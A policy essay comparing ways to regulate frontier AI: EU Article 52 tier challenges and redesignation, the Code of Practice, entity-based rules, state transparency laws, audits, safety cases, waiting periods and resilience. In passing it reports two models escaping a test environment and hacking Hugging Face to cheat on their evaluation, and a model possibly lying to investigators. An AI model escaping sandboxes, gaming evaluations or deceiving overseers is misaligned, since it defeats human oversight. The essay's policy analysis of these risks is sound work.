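A regulator that grades models before anyone understands them will place some too high and others too low. If a model is placed too high, its developer needs a way to show this, or the model will stay under stricter rules than it warrants. The regulator also needs a way to raise a model's tier, because new tools or a newly discovered ability can make the model more dangerous than its first assessors thought. Neither process helps if it is too slow or expensive to use, as happened with De Novo classification for medical devices in its first 15 years.

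### Article 52 step by step

Article 52 of the EU AI Act covers both contesting and revising a model's tier. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. For now, the usual trigger is the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for developers to estimate a model's compute before its main training run, so the notification deadline can pass before the model has been trained.

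With its notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must prove this. If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it first sends a draft decision and hears the developer's reply. The model stays in the higher category, with its extra duties, until the developer learns that the Commission has accepted its argument. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.

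A developer that successfully contests its model's tier has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse the decision.

The Commission can also move a model up by designating it, even if its compute is below the threshold. The duties then start when the developer learns of the decision. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if "objective, detailed and new reasons" have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. A wrongly designated model that stays in use for a year would therefore spend at least half that time in the wrong category.

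This right to reassessment covers only models that the European Commission has designated. The developer of a model above the compute threshold can argue its case at notification, when the evidence is thinnest, but Article 52 gives it no explicit right to do so again later. The Commission does say in its FAQ that it may consider information that arrives after the notification and may set conditions for a future reassessment. A legislature could close the gap by extending the right to reassessment to models above the threshold.

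### What counts as evidence

Most developers who contest the category will probably argue that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, which can be forecasts if the model isn't finished. It strongly advises developers to include any other information relevant to capability, such as the number of parameters, the training data and the tools the model will use. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

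Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Its smaller models suggest that the new one will correctly answer 60% of the questions on a hard benchmark, while the best existing models answer 90%. The developer has a good case for contesting the model's tier. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would need much stronger evidence.

The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and expects their level to rise, so a model with no case for a challenge in 2023 could have a good one in 2026. Successful challenges can therefore have some of the same effect as raising the compute threshold, one model at a time. But they show only that a model is behind the frontier, so a dangerous model could avoid the category this way unless the Commission designates it.

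A developer can also concede that its model is among the most capable but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The developer can't rely on safeguards, existing or planned, to make this argument. This makes sense, because if a model left the category because of its safeguards, the developer would no longer have a legal duty to keep them. The category therefore ranks models by hazard and gives no credit for measures that lower the risk.

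The boundary between a safeguard and a lack of ability can be unclear. For example, a developer might remove virology papers from the training data so that its model never learns the subject. The guidelines treat the choice of training data as information about capability, but the Code of Practice lists data filtering as a safeguard. The Commission would have to decide which description applies.

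### Models similar to one already assessed

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reduces the duties for a model that resembles an older one, because repeating every test for every minor model would waste effort. It sets the conditions separately for each risk, so a new model can count as similar for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

The older model, called a "safe reference model", must have passed a full risk assessment, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. The company must also know the model well. The Code assumes that a company knows its own models, but a company using a competitor's model needs everything a full assessment would require, including the weights. There must be no other good reason to think that the older model's risks are unacceptable.

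The new model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm, if it scores at most negligibly higher on quick benchmarks, and if nothing known about its design or safeguards would materially raise the risk. The company can then skip outside evaluation for that risk. If the new model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

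The Code's standard for a well-understood model is lenient in places. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment, although its release date is no evidence that it is safe. The AI Office must receive the report but doesn't have to approve it. If the new model and the reference both get nearly every question right on a quick biology test, the test can't show whether the new one is more dangerous. Under the Code, developers are expected to use state-of-the-art benchmarks and a safety margin, but these help only where harder tests exist.

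A reference model can lose its status, for example after a serious incident. Companies that relied on it then have six months to find another reference model or complete the tests they skipped. Six months is a long time to leave a model under lighter duties after the reason for them has gone.

### One model from forecast to regrading

A hypothetical model will take 2 × 10^26 operations to train, four times as many as its predecessor, which is in the second of four tiers for cyberattacks. Before training, the developer forecasts a 30% chance that the new model will reach the third tier. Its provisional tier is at least the second, because it will probably be at least as capable as its predecessor. But a 30% chance is enough to justify the third tier's protection against theft from the first day, since nobody can undo a theft. The third tier's limits on release can wait. If the plan changes,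 for example to add more compute or extra training on hacking tasks, the developer should make a new forecast.

Samwald and colleagues require lighter tests during training, at points that the company chooses in advance and can define by time, compute or stage of development. For example, the company might test at 2.5 × 10^25 operations and at each doubling, which gives four checks by the end of the run. It also needs checks during post-training, when abilities can improve a lot with little extra compute.

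A score above the forecast should raise the provisional grade at once, because a thief could already take the weights. A score below the forecast shouldn't lower the grade yet, because the model is unfinished and a light test sets only a lower bound on what it can do.

Before release, the developer does the full assessment. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations and normally requires outside evaluators. The developer also has to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. For this model, one such condition might be that someone publishes a reliable way around its cyber filter. If that happens, the developer can't easily claim that it makes no difference.

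After release, several kinds of change should lead to a new grade:

| Change | Example | What should happen to the grade |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or more computation per answer | The model gains a browser and can work for days | New tests before the change reaches customers, and a higher grade if they show more ability |
| New attackers or methods | A working jailbreak spreads online | A higher grade for any hazard that the broken safeguard was containing |
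| Serious incident or near miss | The model breaks into a real company's network | A higher provisional grade until the investigation ends |
| Better tests | A new cyber range includes active defenders | A move in either direction |
| Better defences | Suppliers begin to screen all orders for synthetic DNA | A lower grade for biological misuse, if the screening works |

The first four changes match grounds on which the Code requires companies to update their reports. A single incident can outweigh a good test result. In the earlier invented example, a clean test cut the probability that a model belonged in the higher tier to 0.2%, below the 1% cut-off. If an incident then occurs that is 20 times as likely with a model that belongs in the higher tier as with one that doesn't, the probability rises to about 4%, and the model should move back up.

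Under the Code, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement. The new risk assessment only has to be finished within a "reasonable amount of time". Giving the model a higher provisional tier would protect people in the meantime.

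Incidents involving one company's model can also be a reason to reassess another's. As Stan reported, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. Under the Code, an incident like this is grounds for any signatory with a similar model to update its report.

### Whether models should move down as the frontier advances

A model doesn't become harmless because a stronger one exists, but it does build up a record of use. How much that record is worth depends on how often the harm would have shown itself. Let p be the probability that the model belongs in the higher tier, and d the chance that such a model would cause a visible incident in any six months. If a model that belongs in the lower tier never causes one, then after n half-years without an incident:

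new probability = p(1 − d)^n / [p(1 − d)^n + 1 − p]

Suppose a model has a 10% probability of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 30% chance of causing observed harm in any six months. Six months without observed harm lower the probability that the model is dangerous to 7.2%, and it falls below 1% after three and a half years. If the chance of observing harm is only 1%, getting below 1% takes about 120 years. A clean record is therefore good evidence about frequent harms such as fraud, but almost no evidence about rare ones such as engineered epidemics.

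The record also has to come from the version in use. The European Commission treats every version that a developer builds from the same main training run as one model, so the developer can't escape its duties by renaming a product. But two years of safe use of an early version are weak evidence about a later version with more training and better tools.

The release of a stronger model can still make a particular duty on a weaker one less useful. The Code exempts a model from its security requirements if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, many closed models could qualify for this exemption within a year of release. The comparison should cover each hazard separately, since a model can be weaker overall and still be better at writing malware.

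The regulator should review duties one at a time and ask how much harm each still prevents. The duty to protect a model against theft can lapse when a stronger model is freely available. Incident reporting takes little effort and should continue for as long as people use the model, because new tools can still make it more dangerous.

### Whether the EU can do this work

The EU's evaluation unit had a reported 36 staff in July 2026. Suppose 12 developers each have one leading model and update their report on it every six months, or 24 reports a year. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If five people spend 20 working days checking each risk, one report takes 400 person-days and all 24 take 9,600. Thirty-six people each working 220 days a year supply only 7,920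 person-days, even if they do nothing else.

The unit can manage if it leaves most of the testing to developers and examines a few models closely. Companies must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also allows the Commission to appoint outside experts and demand access to source code, weights and internal systems, including all the access that a company's own employees have. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if it has preliminary grounds to think that the developer has broken the Act. It could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer has followed the rules.

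Even with access, people can disagree about how to interpret a test. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured what GPT-6 Astra could do. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and refuses 20, this method gives a score of 60%, while counting refusals as failures gives 40%. OpenAI's method is the cautious one, but a developer contesting its model's category would have a reason to count refusals as failures. Martino Lena wants a public list of where developers make such judgements, so that the AI Office can compare them. This would take far less work than repeating the tests.

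Moving models up a tier seems harder for the EU than hearing challenges to a model's tier. Designation is the way to move up distilled models that fall below the compute threshold, but the Commission has given low priority to the criteria for designation, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026).

The European Commission's pages give no sign that it has designated a model or accepted a developer's challenge. Article 52 requires it to keep an up-to-date public list of models with systemic risk, but its page on the article didn't link to one in October 2026. Its answers on designation and challenges don't name a model either. It may have made decisions that it hasn't published, because the duty to publish is subject to the protection of trade secrets.

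Some challenges may also not have begun, because models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027. The Commission counts every version from one training run as the same model, so this grace period can cover a product released in late 2026 under a new name. Outsiders may be unable to tell which products it covers, because that can depend on unpublished training details.

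## Regulating frontier AI without ranking models

A law can regulate frontier AI without sorting models into risk tiers, which avoids disputes over where each model belongs. The law must still set out who has to do what. Some duties, such as halting a release, make sense only if a model is dangerous, so a law without tiers may still depend on somebody measuring the danger later.

### Regulating the developer

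*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. It compares frontier AI with finance. A drug rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so American regulators supervise the bank as well. Frontier AI resembles banking in this respect, because developers keep changing their systems and attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

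Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method, or an AI company's employee might sabotage its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine pairing a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons with a much weaker model that knows about them. A regulator who graded each model separately could miss the danger of the pair.

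They also argue that developers will avoid looking for dangerous properties if finding them brings new duties. This would be harmful, because the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about the models. The objection is strongest when models are placed in a low tier by default, since a high default tier gives developers a reason to test.

Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. An accountant can check this without knowing anything about the models. The regulator also doesn't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. A company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or running, and report risky decisions in between.

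A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting a $2.4 billion programme among three subsidiaries that spend $800 million each. Courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a split would be especially easy to spot here, because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

Small developers are a harder problem, because a company that spends $50 million modifying an open-weight model is far below the threshold, no matter what the modified model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still supervise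 the largest developers, because the most advanced systems will pose risks of their own.

After choosing which companies to regulate, policymakers must still decide what to require of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe duties ranging from publishing information to undergoing inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants. A company can publish information before anyone understands its models, but an inspector with the power to stop a training run has to decide when a model is too dangerous, which is the same judgement needed to place a model in a risk tier.

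### The same duties for every large developer

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois are at the lighter end of this range. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the California law has three main duties:

- Large developers publish a safety framework covering governance, safeguards, cybersecurity and the risk of catastrophe from models used inside the company.
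- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report before deploying a model, with its intended uses, its restrictions, a summary of the risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.
- Frontier developers report safety incidents to the state.

Developers can redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The New York and Illinois laws take the same approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this approach as an emerging consensus and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples.

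Under mandatory transparency, the state doesn't have to know how dangerous a model is, because the developer sets its own thresholds and grades its own models. The American Enterprise Institute considers this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that companies can comply whether their standards are strict or lax.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the California law, presents the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies know the most about their models, so the law relies on them to design the precautions and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The report finds that California still has important choices to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It also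 concludes that the state needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over building better AI.

Regulation seems to rely on AI companies' claims more than it verifies them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without strong outside verification, officials may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the expert report that preceded the law, which used the example of the tobacco industry to show that companies can mislead the public even when the evidence is available.

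California may soon go further. On 18 November 2026, the Governor announced recommendations for baseline standards set by the state, independent testing during training and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These would close some of the gaps, but they require more knowledge than the present law does, because somebody would have to write the standards and decide what counts as an emergency.

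### Outside auditors

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. These steps carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

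An auditor checking whether a company has kept its promises needs access to records and staff, but little knowledge of the model's dangers. Such an audit might have found the gap in Anthropic's classifier before eleven months had passed. Judging whether the promises are good enough is much harder. METR tried to do this for Anthropic's misalignment risk and could offer only a best guess.

Auditors may also depend on the companies they audit. TNW (2026) describes a company that paid for an investigation into itself and supplied the AI model used in it. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them, because a version of it had taken part in the incident they were investigating.

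An auditor's power also depends on what happens after a bad report. Under a voluntary accord, a company that breaks its commitment by ignoring its auditor may not be breaking the law.

### A safety argument for each model

Instead of placing models in tiers, a regulator could require developers to show that each model is safe enough, using an argument that engineers call a safety case. For biological weapons, a developer might argue that its model can't give much help, that its safeguards stop the help from reaching an attacker, or that the attacker would fail anyway. The developer would have to support each claim with evidence, and a reviewer would look for weak points.

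A safety case can account for safeguards and for a model's particular weaknesses, which a shared set of tiers may miss. But it requires more knowledge than the other alternatives. "Safe enough" is also a boundary, so the regulator has in effect created two tiers, one for models that may go ahead and one for those that may not.

Anthropic's argument that its misalignment risk is low shows how demanding this can be. The METR reviewers agreed with the conclusion but found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. A regulator would have let the models continue if it accepted the reviewers' best guess, but would have stopped them if it required confidence. The regulator therefore has to choose a default, as it does with tiers.

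The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, comes closest to such a test among current federal proposals. It defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk as mitigation that ensures a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk, given the probability and size of both. Licensed verifiers would use this standard to assess the largest developers' precautions, but they would assess each developer's whole framework, not just one model.

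Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefits a year, and the catastrophe it might cause would cost $500 billion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as:

P(catastrophe) × $500 billion < $20 billion, so P(catastrophe) < 4% a year

If expert estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, they fall on both sides of the limit, so the verifier has the same problem as a regulator choosing between two tiers. The test also allows more danger from a more profitable model, even if the people who might die in a catastrophe get few of the benefits. In this invented case, a 3.9% yearly chance of catastrophe would pass.

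Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it leaves technical methods to the verifiers instead of fixing them in law. Verifiers can then adopt better methods as they are developed, but this doesn't help where no method exists yet.

### Waiting periods and bans

A rule can also apply to a specific activity, whatever grade the model would have received. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a law that would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. The recommended wait is 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

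To apply the rule, a regulator needs to know whether a model is much more capable than earlier ones and what the company is using it for. Nobody has to estimate the probability that the model will escape control. The wait gives testers time to look for problems before the model influences the next model.

The rule would be hard to enforce. A company could divide one large improvement into several small ones, each below the level that triggers a wait. It could also describe work on a model's abilities as safety research, and only someone inside the company would be likely to notice. Amodei's proposal therefore includes outside evaluators with the same access as employees.

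The delay may also be short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated when superintelligence would arrive, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In their estimates, waiting 60 days after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and waiting 14 days delayed it by 37. Research would continue during each wait with the best AI model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

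For example, suppose the old model lets a company do research 1.8 times as fast as its staff could alone, and the new one raises this to 2. During a 60-day wait for the new model, the company does 108 days' worth of work instead of 120. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 12 days' worth in six days. The loss is larger if each new model is a big improvement on the last.

The estimate of 126 days depends on a forecast of a process that nobody has observed in full. But even a simple upper limit for Anthropic's version is low. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that reaching a critical level would take six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. Häggström, who had earlier compared the industry to a car driving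 through fog near the Grand Canyon, wants it to stop.

Amodei thinks a full stop to AI development is infeasible and undesirable, given AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times reports that this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that a short delay can be useful, although the company might have fixed many of these issues anyway.

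Other critics distrust the source of the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's earlier essay by asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company shapes the rules in its own favour. The waiting period could work against the leader, however, because Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier. Under a similar law, a company that was catching up wouldn't have to wait.

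The rest of the plan does involve grading. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, it includes risk assessments, mandatory tests whose results could block training or release, and capability thresholds that block models without matching gains in safety. Those thresholds would in effect be risk tiers.

An outright ban needs less measurement than a threshold if the law can define the activity clearly. The EU can ban social scoring without testing how capable the underlying model is. Self-improvement is much harder to define, because models already write code and run experiments for their developers. California's November recommendations would let the state cap this kind of work, but a cap, like a threshold, requires someone to decide how much to allow.

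### Preparing society instead of grading models

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how slowly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also want to reform institutions.

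Preparing for attacks requires knowing which harms are plausible, but not which model an attacker will use. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a dangerous order whether the customer got help from a frontier model, an old open-weight one or a textbook. Such defenses also work against models from small developers that entity-based regulation misses, and from countries whose companies a regulator can't inspect.

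The 2025 survey of biology experts gives this approach some support. The experts' median estimate of epidemic risk fell from 1.5% to 0.4% when they assumed mandatory DNA screening and safeguards on AI models. The survey combined the two measures, so it doesn't show how much screening alone would reduce the risk.

Resilience has fewer obvious uses against loss of control, because nobody knows which systems would need protecting. Building resilience can also be too slow. Between April and December 2026, models went from first beating UK AISI's weakly defended test network to taking over its hardest one. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old computers can't keep up with attackers whose tools improve that fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing harm can catch up.

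Ball and Ramakrishnan support massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread, and they expect much of that protection to come from frontier models. Governments would still have to decide how to regulate those models.

### Two federal proposals

Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a six-point AI safety framework in October 2026. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the federal agency NIST would write standards for frontier models, government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. A committee aide suggested that tests for weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be able to check whether AI agents deceive their operators.

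The framework does sort models by hazard, at least roughly. It calls for "heightened review and oversight" of systems that show dangerous capabilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that may bypass safety controls. This creates two levels, and somebody would have to define and test the boundary between them. The framework has no legislative text and doesn't yet specify how to enforce the standards.

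The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, sorts developers instead. It treats every general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, and gives developers more duties as their revenue and spending rise. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the duties:

| Class of developer | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Transparency reports for new models and reports of critical safety incidents |
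| Large | A published safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration |
| Very large | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A developer must have revenue as well as spending to fall in the large class, so a start-up that had spent $5 billion but sold nothing would need neither a framework nor an audit. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so it would need a new law to cover smaller developers whose models turned out to be dangerous.

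The bill allows the Secretary of Commerce to restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", without grading models in advance. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal requires a new finding. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The order can apply to internal use, and the summary mentions no requirement that the developer has broken a rule. The lack of such a requirement is an advantage over the EU's urgent power, which requires grounds to suspect a breach.

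The Secretary would still need to learn of the danger in time. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that only the verifiers of the very large developers (about five companies) must refer an imminent risk to the Secretary. The bill also gives officials no power to demand documents when they investigate an incident.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Amodei would instead make federal law primarily a minimum that states could exceed, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

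### Comparing the approaches

Governments can combine these approaches, and most of the proposals above do. For example, a government can use companies' spending to decide which ones to supervise, have auditors check their promises, and fund better defences. The approaches differ mainly in when somebody has to judge a model's danger, and in what happens if that judgement is wrong.

| Approach | Knowledge needed about a model's dangers | Burden | Ease of evasion | Response to surprise |
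|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Enough to place the model on one side of a boundary, or a default for doubtful cases | Heavy in the top tier, light below it | Developers can test weakly or dispute the grade | Slow, unless the regulator can raise a grade at once |
| Entity-based regulation | None to decide whom to cover, more for duties such as halts | Falls on a few rich companies, including their harmless models | Splitting a company is easy to spot, but small developers are outside the law | Good inside the covered companies, absent elsewhere |
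| Same transparency duties for all large developers | None for the state, since developers grade their own models | Light | Vague frameworks are easy to comply with | Reports bring news of the danger but no power to stop it |
| Outside audits | Little to check promises, much to judge whether they are enough | Moderate | Companies may choose lenient auditors | Good if auditors are present all year and someone acts on their reports |
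| Safety argument for each model | The most, since the developer must show that every serious risk is acceptable | Heavy, and may block safe models | Developers can leave out harms that nobody has named | Good only if someone notices when an assumption fails |
| Waiting periods and bans | Little about danger, but the regulator must recognise the activity | Weeks or months for a wait, permanent for a ban | Companies can split upgrades or relabel research | A wait gives testers time to find the problem |
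| Preparing society | Which harms are plausible, whatever the model | Falls on taxpayers, hospitals and suppliers | Attackers must find an unprotected target | Good for slow or familiar harms, poor for fast or new ones |
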